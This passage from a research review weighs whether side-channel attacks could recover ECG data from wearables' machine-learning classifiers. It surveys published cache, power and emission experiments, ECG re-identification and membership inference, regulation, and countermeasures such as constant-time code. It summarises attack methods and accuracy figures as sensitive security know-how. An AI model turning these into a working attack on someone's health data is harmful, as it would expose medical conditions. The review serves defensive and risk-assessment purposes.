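The timing signals may be the easiest kind of help to do without. Sanjaya and Mishra recognised the end of each inference from its pattern in the trace. On the FPGA, Liu and colleagues used emissions from the chip itself to start each recording. They also shifted their test traces in time at random, which made the attack noticeably less accurate, but it remained mostly effective. In all these cases, though, the researchers knew an inference was about to happen. An attacker would have to pick it out from hours of other activity.

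Working on bare boards also let researchers such as Liu and colleagues try different places on the board and measure where the signal was clearest. An attacker could take apart their own copy of a finished watch to find the best spot, but they would still have to measure the victim's watch through its case.

Few of the experiments tested whether an attack prepared on one unit works on another, although every attack on a stranger's device depends on this. The Karlsruhe digit experiment is the main exception, and its results were mixed. On the smaller FPGA, the attack's accuracy on a second board was almost as high as the victim classifier's accuracy on the original digits. On the larger FPGA, accuracy fell from 73.0% on the same board to 55.1% on another board with a freshly compiled circuit. Jeong and colleagues' attack on analog-to-digital converters carried over to other chips, but it targeted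 a much simpler circuit than a neural network.

An attacker would also have to profile the device with data that resembles the victim's. Sanjaya and Mishra tested this by preparing their attack on one collection of images and using it on another. Between two similar collections of photographs, the ROC-AUC fell only from 0.907 to 0.860, but between dissimilar collections it was generally close to chance. An attacker who profiled a heart monitor with public ECGs would need the victim's ECG to be similar enough to them.

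## What has been shown on ECG data and on real wearables?

Nobody seems to have published the attack in the fitness-tracker scenario, though it may still be possible. Searches of arXiv, PubMed Central and the wider web up to December 2026, covering ECG, heart-rate and activity data, found no experiment that recovered such data from the power draw or emissions of a trained model. The searches didn't cover optical pulse readings separately and would have missed private company tests.

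In the closest published work, some researchers have attacked programs or circuits that process health data, but not inside a finished watch. Others have recorded the emissions of commercial wearables without recovering any sensor readings.

### Inferring ECG labels through the cache

In 2023, Liu, Miao and colleagues used a software-only side-channel attack on a classifier to infer whether ECGs were normal or abnormal (*Side Channel-Assisted Inference Leakage from Machine Learning-based ECG Classification*). They did not measure power or emissions. They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who recorded emissions from FPGAs.

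The classifier used dynamic time warping (DTW), a way of comparing signals whose features don't line up in time. Suppose signal A is 0, 0, 3, 0 and signal B is 0, 3, 0, 0. Both contain the same spike, but it comes one step later in A. The squared differences between matching positions add up to 0 + 9 + 9 + 0 = 18, which makes the signals look quite different. DTW can match one point in a signal to several points in the other, so the spikes pair up and the total falls to 0.

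If $\gamma(i,j)$ is the lowest cost of matching the first $i$ points of A with the first $j$ points of B, then:

$$\gamma(i,j) = (a_i - b_j)^2 + \min\{\gamma(i-1,j),\ \gamma(i-1,j-1),\ \gamma(i,j-1)\}$$

The three options in the brackets correspond to moving forward in A only, in both signals, or in B only. In the example, the best sequence of moves is A, both, both, B. A classifier can use the final cost to find which stored examples a new heartbeat most resembles.

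Liu, Miao and colleagues noticed that the program tended to choose a different mix of moves depending on whether the two ECGs were both labelled normal, both labelled abnormal, or one of each. They tested this on a public collection of 133 normal and 67 abnormal ECGs, which makes 19,900 possible pairs.

They observed the moves through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data and instructions. Another program on the same computer can sometimes tell from the cache which instructions the classifier has just used. The code for the three moves was too close together in memory to monitor separately, so they monitored only one and trained a program to identify the type of pair from it.

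| Actual pair | Identified as normal | Identified as abnormal | Identified as mixed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 2,204 | 2 | 426 | 83.7% |
| Both abnormal | 6 | 643 | 48 | 92.3% |
| Mixed | 470 | 5 | 2,166 | 82.0% |

Overall accuracy was 84.0%, compared with about 44% for always guessing "mixed". With a perfect record of the same move, accuracy was 84.8%, so noise in the cache measurements made little difference.

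Most of the attack's errors were between normal and mixed pairs, and it mistook about 18% of mixed pairs for normal ones. These errors matter if a device compares the wearer's heartbeat with a stored normal example. In that case, a normal pair means that the wearer's heartbeat is normal, and a mixed pair means that it isn't.

The test was also easier than an attack on a stranger would be. Liu, Miao and colleagues divided the pairs, not the ECGs, between training and testing. Each ECG belongs to 199 pairs, so almost every ECG in the test had probably appeared in training too. Accuracy could be lower on a new person's heartbeat.

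The attacker in this study needs malicious software on the device, perhaps an app the wearer was tricked into installing, but doesn't have to come near the wearer. The study isn't evidence about power measurements or electromagnetic probes. The experiment ran on a Dell desktop whose processor cores share a large cache, and a simple microcontroller in a fitness band may have no comparable cache. The researchers mention ECG products from Apple, Samsung and Huawei but don't show that any of them use DTW.

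The weakness that Maji and colleagues exploited in floating-point code is still relevant, because DTW also takes different steps for different data. Liu, Miao and colleagues didn't test whether those steps would be visible in a power trace.

### Power measurements and health data

Perez-Tirador, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied leaked power signals in *Side-channel attacks and countermeasures for heart rate retrieval from ECG characterization device*, which brings their work closer to the tracker scenario. They report that randomly changing the supply voltage can hide the heart rate in these signals, which implies that an observer could otherwise retrieve it.

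Their device uses Hermite characterisation, which fits a sum of standard wave-like curves to a heartbeat and records how much of each curve is needed. It doesn't appear to run a trained model such as a neural network, which learns its weights from examples. *A Low-Latency, Low-Power FPGA Implementation of ECG Signal Characterization Using Hermite Polynomials* (2021), from two of the same universities, describes dedicated hardware for this kind of processing.

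Heart rate is also much easier to recover than a waveform, because an observer needs to know only how often the heart beats, not the shape of each beat. But the observer can't tell from a heart rate of 70 whether the rhythm is normal.

Three years earlier, two students worked with Ruzica Jevtic, a researcher on the heart-rate study, on a prototype that encrypted an ECG before sending it to a hospital. They simulated attacks on the encryption key, not on the heartbeat. Universidad CEU San Pablo's *Two students investigate how to stop heart hacking* (2022) said very little was known about attacks on wearables that measure ECGs.

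Jeong and colleagues' recovery of an ECG from power measurements is still the most detailed, but the leak came from an analog-to-digital converter, not an AI model.

Siyadatzadeh, Mehrafrooz and colleagues (2025), in *P2W*, measured the power draw of neural networks trained on health data, including ECGs. They used a development board with a 32-bit microcontroller, a kind of chip that could plausibly run a classifier in a wearable. But they wanted to copy the network rather than recover its input.

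Researchers trained thousands of practice networks, ran each one on a board with the same input, and trained another neural network to estimate the weights from the power draw. They could then approximate a target network's weights from a single power trace. They used ECG data only to train some of the practice networks. The target networks classified data on brain activity, diabetes and sleep.

After a little further training, the copied networks were 97% accurate on average, compared with 37% for networks trained from scratch on the same small datasets. This comparison overstates the benefit of copying, because the networks trained from scratch scored only 31% and 43% on two of the three tasks, which had two equally common answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%.

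Siyadatzadeh and colleagues showed that power measurements can reveal something about a health model's weights. More importantly for the wearer, they kept the input the same throughout, so their experiment does not show whether power measurements can reveal an unknown heartbeat.

### Flexible circuits for the skin

Some future wearables may use flexible electronics instead of ordinary silicon chips. Flexible circuits have thin transistors on materials such as plastic, so they can bend with the body. Developers have proposed them for health monitors and smart bandages. These circuits have room for only a few thousand components, so designers build a small neural network's weights permanently into the hardware.

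*Side Channel Vulnerability Analysis of Flexible Neuromorphic Circuits* (Pal, Sapui and Tahoori, 2025) examines whether the power draw of these circuits reveals their inputs. It covers a digital version, which computes with ones and zeros, and an analog version, which computes directly with voltages.

For the digital version, they predicted how many bits would flip for each possible input and compared the predictions with the power traces. They recovered inputs with a success rate of 70% to 85% after about 4,000 to 5,000 traces. For the analog version, they trained a neural network to estimate the input voltages, and the success rate reached 90% to 95% after about 8,000 to 9,000 traces. They don't explain how close an estimated voltage had to be to count as a success.

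None of the inputs were ECG waveforms. The researchers used four standard datasets, including measurements of iris flowers and seeds. The one that sounds most like health-monitor data, Cardio, gives the network 21 separate numbers for each case rather than a continuous signal.

The power traces came from simulations rather than physical circuits. The paper describes some traces as "experimentally captured", but its description of the set-up shows that the researchers calculated the power draw with circuit-design software. For the analog attack, they modeled the circuits' leakage with mathematical functions, then added random noise. The attacker's network could recover the inputs partly because the researchers had built a learnable relationship into the data.

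A real circuit could be harder to attack than a simulated one. In the simulations, the analog classifier for the Cardio data drew less than 9 microwatts, roughly a thousandth of what the health-monitoring chip by Machetti and colleagues draws while multiplying matrices, and the part that depends on the input would be smaller still. Bending, temperature and humidity also change how flexible transistors behave. But Pal and colleagues note that these circuits lack robust protective packaging, which could make them easier to measure.

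The attack on the digital version also has to combine thousands of traces of the same input, and a sensor on someone's skin is unlikely to produce the same input that many times. The analog attack might not need this repetition, because the attacker's network, once trained on the circuit's leakage, can estimate a voltage from a single trace.

### Which app is open on a smartwatch?

In *MagWatch*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded the magnetic emissions of four consumer smartwatches with mobile network connections: two Apple models, a Xiaomi and a Huawei. Unlike most researchers who work with bare boards, they left other electronic devices running nearby to make the conditions more realistic.

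The researchers opened each of 16 apps 100 times, including apps for music, messages, maps, payments, heart rate and fitness. They trained a neural network on 80% of the recordings and used it to identify the app in the rest. Its average accuracy was above 90%, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Each app had only 20 test recordings, so one mistake changed that app's score by 5 percentage points.

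The network sometimes confused the heart-rate app with the fitness app, and the map apps with one another. Xu and colleagues suggest that similar apps turn on the same hardware, such as the heart-rate sensor or satellite navigation. If so, an observer could learn that the heart-rate sensor was on without learning the wearer's heart rate.

They also identified what someone was doing within an app. In Spotify, the network distinguished between skipping a song, pausing the music and switching devices with 90% to 96% accuracy. Accuracy was between 78% and 86% for three activities in WeChat and three in Outlook. These activities reveal something about the wearer's habits, but the researchers didn't recover any message contents or sensor readings.

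MagWatch would also have been much too slow to follow an ECG classifier's calculations. In the design by Busia and colleagues, an entire inference could run between two MagWatch measurements.

The attack's accuracy declined gradually with distance at first, fell sharply beyond 7.5 centimetres, and was below 20% at 12.5 centimetres. *The Privacy Risk on Your Wrist* (2026), an article from the Worcester Polytechnic Institute, where several of the researchers work, gives the range for accurate results as about 5 inches (12.7 centimetres), but at that distance the attack would usually have been wrong. About 3 inches (7.5 centimetres) would be a better summary of the results.

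The attack was 93% accurate when an app started from scratch, but only 16% accurate when the app was already partly loaded in the watch's memory. An app that someone checks several times a day may well be in memory already, so the wearer's most frequent activities could be among the hardest to identify.

Xu and colleagues made the task easier by keeping the watch still and closing all background apps. They say walking and other movement would add noise. They also held the battery charge between 60% and 80% for most of the experiments, though in a separate test accuracy changed little even at 10%.

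All four watches had mobile network connections, which Xu and colleagues expect to produce stronger emissions. WPI notes that the research didn't include watches with only Bluetooth. A basic fitness band might therefore be harder to monitor this way.

### A message from a dog tracker

*A Case Study Exploring Side-Channel Attacks On Pet Wearables* (Levina, Varyukhin and colleagues, 2021) describes the only experiment here that recovered text from a commercial wearable's emissions. The device was a discontinued dog activity tracker with motion, light and temperature sensors. The researchers recorded its processor's emissions while it prepared a message for a server.

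The tracker converted the message to Base64, a way of writing data in ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone who sees the result can convert it back, because Base64 isn't encryption. The researchers report recovering two fragments from the emissions. One contained a software version number and the word "tracker", and the other the instruction "sendAnimalParams". The second fragment ends just where the dog's data would presumably begin.

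The fragments consist of message formatting, which may be the same every time. Levina and colleagues don't report recovering any activity data, and they give little detail about how they turned patterns in the traces into exact letters or how often they failed. They also held the probe within 2 millimetres of the processor, turned off other equipment nearby, and opened the case because the signal was much weaker with it closed.

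A tracker that converts its readings into a message might leak them during the conversion, even if it doesn't run a classifier.

### The gap between the scenario and the experiments

Every experiment here lacks at least one part of the fitness-tracker scenario.

| Study | Device | What the researchers recovered | What is missing from the tracker scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Miao and colleagues | Desktop computer | Labels for pairs of ECGs | A wearable; power or emissions |
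| Perez-Tirador and colleagues | ECG characterisation device | Heart rate | A trained model; the waveform |
| Siyadatzadeh and colleagues | Microcontroller board | Approximate model weights | The wearer's data |
| Pal and colleagues | Simulated flexible circuits | Inputs to small classifiers | Physical hardware; ECGs |
| Xu and colleagues | Four smartwatches | The app and some activities within it | Sensor readings |
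| Levina and colleagues | Opened dog tracker | Fragments of a message | A trained model; sensor readings |

The lack of a published attack may partly reflect what is convenient to study. Researchers usually test neural networks on image datasets, which makes it easier to compare a new attack with earlier ones. Development boards are also easier to work with than commercial watches.

Another reason may be that real watches are hard to measure. MagWatch lost most of its accuracy by the time its sensor was about a hand's width from the watch, although it only had to detect large changes, such as an app starting up. The differences between heartbeats are likely to be much smaller. But MagWatch used a small, slow magnetic sensor, so we can't infer from its range how far away a faster, more sensitive probe would work.

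An attack that works on images may not work on ECGs. An ECG contains far fewer numbers than a photograph, which might make it easier to recover. But abnormal beats can look very similar to normal ones, and normal beats differ between people. An attacker's model could learn to recognise the people in its training data instead of the condition it was supposed to detect. A convincing test would therefore need ECGs from people whose data the attacker had not used for profiling, and a finished watch running its own classifier on a moving wrist.

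## What would a leak reveal about the wearer, and are there easier ways to learn it?

At minimum, an observer could learn that a heart app is running. A rhythm label would reveal more, and a full waveform would reveal the most. Membership in a medical training set has no fixed place in this order because it can reveal anything from a hospital visit to a diagnosis.

MagWatch showed that someone within a few centimetres of a smartwatch can often tell which app is opening. Many healthy people use heart apps, so detecting one opening reveals little about the wearer's health. A person who takes an ECG several times a day may be worried about their heart, but an observer would have to stay that close for a long time to notice the pattern.

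A label such as "atrial fibrillation" is more harmful because anyone can understand it, including an employer or an insurer. The wearable can also assign the wrong label. The Apple Heart Study recruited 419,297 people with no history of atrial fibrillation and offered an ECG patch to those whose watches detected an irregular pulse. *Remote Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring in the Era of Smart Wearables* reports that 84% of the alerts were correct, though only a limited number of people returned their patches. At that rate, an observer who read every alert perfectly would still be misled by about one in six.

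### Who is the wearer?

Anyone with the full ECG waveform can work out the label, and can also compare the waveform with other ECGs. Suppose an attacker has a known person's ECG, and that person once volunteered for a research study. If the attacker finds a matching ECG in the study's anonymous records, they can read everything stored with it, such as medical history and genetic data.

Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data*, tested this with 864,283 hospital ECGs from 72,455 people. They trained a neural network to turn each ECG into 128 numbers that would be similar for ECGs from the same person and different for ECGs from different people. They then searched for the closest match to a known person's ECG in a collection that contained exactly one other ECG from that person.

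| ECGs in the collection | Correct match from the ECG alone | Correct match if sex and age decade are known | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.2% | 91.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 62.6% | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 60.6% | 0.01% |
| 20,000 | 40.0% | 54.7% | 0.005% |

An intruder could also tell which matches to trust by checking whether the best match was much closer than the second best. In collections of 1,000, this was true in 29% of searches, and 98.7% of those matches were correct.

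The test favored the intruder because the person was always in the collection. A real intruder often wouldn't know whether their target had taken part in a study, and if the target hadn't, the search would return the most similar stranger. The ECGs also came from hospital machines, which record the heart from 12 angles, called leads, while a watch records only one. Macierzanka and colleagues leave single-lead ECGs for future work.

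Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, allowed for people who were missing from the dataset. Their main accuracy figure is 85%, but it fell to 74% in the scenario they consider realistic, where the attacker doesn't know who is in the dataset. At the best setting, the attack wrongly matched 15.6% of the people missing from the dataset to someone in it, and failed to recognise 12.8% of those who were present.

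This study had only 106 participants according to its table, or 109 according to its abstract. Most of them contributed a single long recording, so the attacker probably trained and tested on different parts of the same recording, which is easier than recognising someone from an ECG taken on another day. The hospital study is stronger evidence because it used separate ECGs.

Researchers have published many ECGs without names, assuming that nobody is likely to link them to a person. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) reports that identifying people by their ECGs is 75% to 100% accurate, depending on the device, the length of the test and the time between tests.

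Matching could also combine two datasets that are each fairly harmless. Ghazarian, Zheng and Rakovski (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving ECG Data Analysis with Differential Privacy*, describe a person whose ECG appears in one dataset with their sex and date of birth, and in another with their zip code. Those three facts together single out 87% of US citizens. The scenario is hypothetical, but the hospital results make it plausible for small datasets.

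### Age, sex and disease

Attia, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs*, trained neural networks on ECGs from about half a million patients and tested them on another 275,056. The networks identified sex correctly 90.4% of the time, and their age estimates were off by 6.9 years on average. Always guessing the average age would have been off by roughly 13 years. A later study of 124,415 ECGs, *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms*, reported accuracy of 87% for sex and 83% for whether a person was at least 40.

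Even a wrong estimate of age can reveal something about a person's health. In a smaller group that Attia and colleagues followed for decades, people whose estimated age was more than seven years above their real age were more likely to have high blood pressure, coronary disease or a weak heart. After one man received a 16-year-old donor's heart at the age of 54, his estimated age fell to 50.

These estimates work better on some datasets than on others. Kim, Kwon and colleagues, in *Electrocardiographic Aging and Sex Misclassfication Derived from Artificial Intelligence*, tested one age model on four datasets, and the correlation between estimated and real age ranged from 0.53 to 0.83. The correlation was lowest in UK Biobank, which recruited only middle-aged and older people. A narrow age range lowers the correlation even if the errors are no larger.

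A watch would probably reveal less than a hospital ECG. An Apple Watch records the heart's signal between one arm and the other, which doctors call lead I. In *Symmetric Projection Attractor Reconstruction*, a study of 8,903 people, lead I alone identified sex correctly 70.8% of the time, compared with 86.3% for all 12 leads. The study didn't use the kind of neural network that Attia and colleagues used, so a newer model might do better with one lead.

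People who know the wearer already know their age and sex. These details are more useful to someone who has an ECG without a name, because they shorten the list of people it could belong to.

Disease is different because the wearer may not know they have it. *Development and multinational validation of an ensemble deep learning algorithm* (Aminorroaya, Ribeiro and Oikonomou, 2025) used 266,740 ECGs from 99,205 patients to develop a test for structural heart disease, which includes a weakened heart muscle and faulty valves. The test needs only lead I and tolerates noise. Its ROC-AUC was 0.879, and the results were similar at four other US hospitals and in a Brazilian study. People who did not yet have structural heart disease but scored high had a 2.8 to 5.7 times greater risk of developing it.

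Other single-lead results rest on fewer patients. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a 2022 study that detected weak pumping with an AUC of 0.885, but only 16 patients had the condition, 12 of them with few or no symptoms. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Wearable ECG Device for Differentiating Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, tried to distinguish an inherited thickening of the heart muscle from the kind caused by high blood pressure or athletic training. Their algorithm recognised 22 of 29 patients with the inherited disease and wrongly flagged 4 of 483 others. The ECGs came from existing records, not from the prototype wearable, and the analysis ran on a laptop. If such a test became reliable, a leaked ECG could also reveal something about the wearer's relatives, because the disease is inherited.

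A stolen waveform can therefore become more harmful with time. Someone who keeps it can analyse it again whenever a better algorithm appears, and the wearer can't change their heartbeat as they would a password. Macierzanka and colleagues' network recognised 95.7% of pairs of consecutive outpatient ECGs taken at least a year apart as coming from the same person.

All of these results come from directly recorded ECGs. A waveform reconstructed from power or emissions could be much less accurate, and small errors might hide the details that identify a person or a disease. Jeong and colleagues' reconstruction from an analog-to-digital converter was close enough to the original that such errors would hardly matter, but nobody has shown a similar reconstruction from a classifier in a watch.

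### When membership amounts to a diagnosis

Being in a training set can reveal which hospital somebody visited or which study they joined. If the set contains only patients with one disease, being in it also reveals the disease.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn general features from unlabelled ECGs so that developers can reuse them for many purposes. They trained four types of network on each of five public datasets. The attacker submits a person's ECG to the network and examines the output, without making any physical measurements.

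The results varied widely between datasets. For two datasets of 15 people each, one of which contains only patients with heart failure, two of the network types gave a perfect ROC-AUC of 1. The method required access to the list of numbers the network computes for each ECG, which some services provide. On SHAREE, the dataset with by far the most data, the same method scored between 0.52 and 0.69. With a threshold meant to flag only 1% of outsiders by mistake, it found between 6% and 28% of the members.

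The perfect scores call for a lot of caution. The researchers took the outsiders from other datasets, so the attack may have recognised the recording equipment instead of the person, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue, fairly, that identifying the source hospital would also be a privacy problem, but it is a different one. The groups were also too small to measure a 1% error rate, since one mistake among 15 people is almost 7%. Small dataset size alone can't explain the leakage, because a dataset of seven people leaked less than the two with 15.

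For most wearers, this risk is remote, because someone who buys a watch is not automatically in its training data.

### Is a positive reading right?

Suppose that an observer could read an arrhythmia label from a watch's emissions, that the arrhythmia affects 2% of wearers, and that the reading is correct for 95% of people who have it and 95% of people who don't.

Out of 10,000 wearers, 200 have the arrhythmia, and the observer correctly flags 190 of them. The other 9,800 don't have it, but the observer wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 490 people. That makes 680 positive readings, of which only 190 are right:

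$$P(\text{arrhythmia} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.28$$

So a positive reading is correct about 28% of the time, even though the method is 95% accurate. A negative reading is correct 99.9% of the time, but the observer could have been 98% sure of the same conclusion without measuring anything.

A second reading could make a positive result much more reliable. If its errors are independent of the first reading's errors, about 181 of the 190 affected people would test positive again, but only about 25 of the 490 unaffected people would. About 88% of people with two positive readings would be affected, and about 99% of those with three.

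The errors may well not be independent. A healthy person could have an unusually shaped heartbeat that the observer's model always misclassifies as an arrhythmia, or their watch could differ slightly from the one the observer used for profiling. Another reading would then repeat the error. If half of the 490 false positives recurred in every reading, 245 healthy people would always test positive, and a positive result would be right at most about 45% of the time, however many readings the observer took.

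The observer's prior knowledge matters just as much. If the wearer is elderly and has complained of palpitations, the chance of an arrhythmia might be 20% before any measurement, and one positive reading would then be right about 83% of the time. A relative who knows this would learn more from the same measurement than a stranger would, but would also have more opportunities to find out in other ways.

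### Easier ways to get the same data

Most of the products described earlier send their results to a phone, so someone who can see the unlocked phone gets a clean recording with the date and an explanation. They don't need to profile anything, and they mostly avoid the base-rate problem because they can read the label the watch produced.

Cloud accounts can hold years of this data, and a breach can expose many people at once. In 2021, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported finding an unprotected online database of more than 61 million records from wearables and fitness apps. It belonged to GetHealth, a company that combines health data from different devices. Some records included names and dates of birth.

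Manufacturers can also pass the data on legally. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* warns that they are "very likely to share or sell" it, usually after removing names. This is a generalisation, and companies' policies differ. The same review cites a survey of 106 users of health wearables and apps, in which 53% didn't know how their device handled their personal information. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests many people couldn't say who already has their data.

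Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in consumer wearable technologies*, rated the privacy policies of 17 leading manufacturers on 24 criteria, including data sharing and whether the company promises to tell users about a breach. They rated 76% of the manufacturers as high risk for transparency reporting. These ratings cover written policies, which may not match how a company handles data in practice. *The digital body*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that data often passes to other companies' apps without a clear explanation.

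An attacker might also exploit weak protection on the device itself. Li and colleagues paired their prototype over Bluetooth without a passkey to make development easier, and they plan to replace this method before clinical use. The dog tracker that Levina and colleagues studied prepared its messages in a format that anyone can decode.

An attacker who can get near the wearer might not need the watch. *Sex and age estimation from cardiac signals captured via radar* treats measuring the heart without contact as a privacy concern in itself. Radar doesn't depend on the watch's chip, but it can't replace an ECG because it measures the heart's movement rather than its electrical activity.

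How these routes compare with physical observation depends on who the attacker is.

| Attacker | Easier route | What physical observation could add | Main obstacle to physical observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Data on a poorly protected watch or phone | Very little | The owner is no longer wearing the watch |
| Repairer | Data on a device the owner has unlocked for the repair | Later ECGs, if the repairer tampers with the watch | Getting the recordings back without being noticed |
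| Household member | The phone, a shared account, or a conversation | Readings the wearer keeps locked away | Equipment and expertise |
| Watch manufacturer | Its own app and cloud service | Almost nothing | No reason to try |
| Component supplier | Possibly none | Data from many watches, through a hardware trojan | Designing, hiding and reading the trojan |

Thieves are the attackers people worry about most, but they gain the least from side channels because a stolen watch no longer measures its owner's heart. The protection of any old recordings still on the watch depends on its lock and encryption. A thief could use a side channel to attack the encryption key, but that is a different purpose from inferring live sensor data.

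A household member has the best access to a sleeping wearer, but few people own the equipment or know how to use it. Many could learn the same thing from a pill box or a hospital letter. These easier methods may not work if the wearer keeps their condition secret from the people they live with and protects their phone well, and the harm from a leak could then be severe.

The physical route makes more sense for a component supplier than for any other attacker, because a supplier has no access to the wearer's account but can alter a part before the watch is built. But a supplier would have much more valuable things to steal than heartbeats, such as passwords or encryption keys, and getting caught could destroy its business.

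### Too difficult to worry about?

Most people have good reason not to worry about this attack. An attacker needs expertise, equipment, a matching watch and a few moments very close to a wearer who is taking an ECG, and may get only an unreliable label. Someone with that much skill and patience could usually get better data from the wearer's phone or account.

However, the easier routes may not stay easy. Manufacturers can fix a poorly secured cloud service or app with an update, and wearers can lock their phones, but a leak from the chip's circuits may last as long as the watch. As other protections improve, a determined attacker has more to gain from the physical route.

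If the profile transfers well between units, an attacker could also reuse it on every watch of the same model, so attacks after the first success would take less effort. A heart monitor that runs all day and sits unattended on a bedside table or in a clinic, still connected to a patient, would be a better target than a watch on a moving wrist. Because health data stays sensitive for decades, a manufacturer has reason to consider attacks that are impractical when the product goes on sale.

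An ordinary wearer would gain more from securing their phone and accounts than from a shielded watch. But a company that designs a chip for millions of medical devices should at least measure how much the chip leaks, because it can't easily change the chip later.

### What the rules require

Ordinary tests of electromagnetic emissions check whether a device interferes too much with radios and other equipment. They don't measure what the emissions reveal about the wearer, so a watch could pass easily even if its faint emissions varied with the wearer's data.

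In the United States, manufacturers of connected medical devices must show the FDA how they will keep their products secure. The agency's guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, recommends a threat model that covers the supply chain, manufacturing, maintenance and disposal as well as normal use, which is broad enough to include a trojan or a dishonest repairer. It also recommends judging a weakness by how easily someone could exploit it, because past incidents are a poor guide to how likely an attack is. The guidance doesn't set a limit on power or electromagnetic leakage or prescribe a test for it, so whether leakage is addressed depends largely on whether the manufacturer thinks of it. Li and colleagues, for instance, plan to follow the FDA guidance, but their discussion of security covers Bluetooth and stored files and leaves out side channels.

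A fitness band sold without medical claims usually falls outside these rules, but in the European Union the Cyber Resilience Act covers many such products. The Act lists wearables for health monitoring among its "important" products, which face stricter checks than ordinary ones, and exempts devices covered by the EU's medical device regulations. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most of the other obligations apply from December 2027.

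The Act requires manufacturers to protect the confidentiality of data that a product stores, transmits or otherwise processes, in proportion to the risks. Read literally, this includes heartbeat data while the chip is classifying it. But the Act doesn't explicitly require every wearable to resist power or electromagnetic leakage. A manufacturer could reasonably conclude from its risk assessment that an attack using this leakage is too unlikely to need special protection.

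Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, deals with side channels much more directly. Evaluators of smartcards and similar chips try known attacks, including power and electromagnetic analysis, and give each successful attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and number of samples it needs. A higher total means a more difficult attack. Evaluators score developing an attack separately from repeating it, which would suit the fitness-tracker scenario well because most of the effort there goes into profiling.

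A certificate applies only to the product and functions that the evaluators examined. Many smartwatches contain a separate security chip for payments, and such chips often have a Common Criteria certificate. The certificate is good evidence that the payment keys are hard to extract, but it doesn't cover the main processor, where the watch would normally classify a heartbeat.

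## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

The protections with the strongest evidence for keeping the wearer's data private are a masked neural-network chip and two randomised analog-to-digital converters (ADCs), but a watch would need new hardware to use any of them. Constant-time code needs only a software change and sometimes makes the program faster, but power and electromagnetic leaks remain. Most other protections aim to keep the network's weights secret, which matters to the manufacturer but doesn't necessarily protect the wearer's data.

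### Code that takes the same time for every number

The running time of constant-time code does not depend on the data. Ordinary code for the ReLU activation function checks the sign and then follows one of two paths, which take different times. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji and colleagues replaced it with a version that performs the same steps for every number:

$$\text{output} = {\sim}(x \gg 7)\ \&\ x$$

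For an 8-bit number $x$, the operation $x \gg 7$ copies the sign bit into all eight positions, $\sim$ swaps ones and zeros, and $\&$ keeps a 1 only where both numbers have one.

| Step | Positive number | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 123, or 01111011 | −123, or 10000101 |
| Copy the sign bit | 00000000 | 11111111 |
| Swap ones and zeros | 11111111 | 00000000 |
| Combine with the original | 01111011, or 123 | 00000000, or 0 |

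Floating-point multiplication needed a bigger change. Its timing varied because each number has its own exponent, and the processor has to readjust the result after every step. Maji and colleagues gave all the numbers in a layer the same exponent. For example, weights of 1.75 × 2⁰, −1.32 × 2⁻¹ and 1 × 2⁻² become 1.75, −0.66 and 0.25. The processor can then treat them much like whole numbers, and each weight takes three bytes instead of four.

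They measured the following numbers of clock cycles before and after the changes:

| Operation | ATmega328P | Cortex-M0+ | RISC-V chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, whole numbers | 7–10 → 19 | 1–2 → 9 | 2–3 → 6 |
| ReLU, floating point | 56–68 → 36 | 87–90 → 10 | 56–77 → 6 |
| One floating-point multiplication | 148 → 300 | 201 → 59 | 147 → 8 |
| 25 floating-point multiplications and additions | 6,828 → 8,541 | 8,406 → 2,258 | 7,530 → 209 |

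On the ATmega328P, the 25 multiplications and additions took 25% longer in the protected code, because that processor can multiply only eight bits at a time. The other two processors can multiply 32-bit numbers in a single cycle. The protected code took about a quarter of the original time on the Cortex-M0+ and less than 3% on the RISC-V chip. Most of this gain comes from avoiding slow floating-point software, so a classifier that already uses whole numbers wouldn't get it. Its only change would be a slower ReLU, which would take 3 to 12 extra cycles each time.

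(*Leaky Nets* is inconsistent about the original floating-point ReLU on the ATmega328P. Its cycle counts are 68 for positive sums and 61 for negative ones, but its text describes negative sums as slower. An observer could tell them apart either way.)

These changes protect inputs as well as weights. When Maji and colleagues multiplied all 256 possible readings by the same weight on the ATmega328P, the calculation time no longer varied. They also found that a program can avoid the division that had revealed whole pictures by calculating $(w / 255) \times x$ instead of $w \times (x / 255)$, because the manufacturer can work out $w / 255$ before the device ships.

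The new ReLU's power draw still depends on the sign. Researchers usually check for such differences by comparing two groups of traces with a t-test:

$$t = \frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

Here $m$ is a group's average measurement, $s^2$ is its variance and $n$ is the number of traces. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as evidence of a leak. The constant-time ReLU exceeded that threshold after slightly more than 25 measurements.

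Heartbeats vary, so an attacker can't count on averaging 25 measurements of the same beat and may have to rely on one. If there were 25 measurements in each group and the noise followed a normal distribution, the averages would differ by about 1.3 standard deviations. An attacker guessing the sign from a single measurement would then be right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a rough estimate for a hobby board, but it suggests that changing values can leak as well as constant ones.

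Constant-time multiplication had a similar weakness. Maji and colleagues used statistical analysis of power traces to identify the sign and size of a weight. They recommend special hardware for stronger protection.

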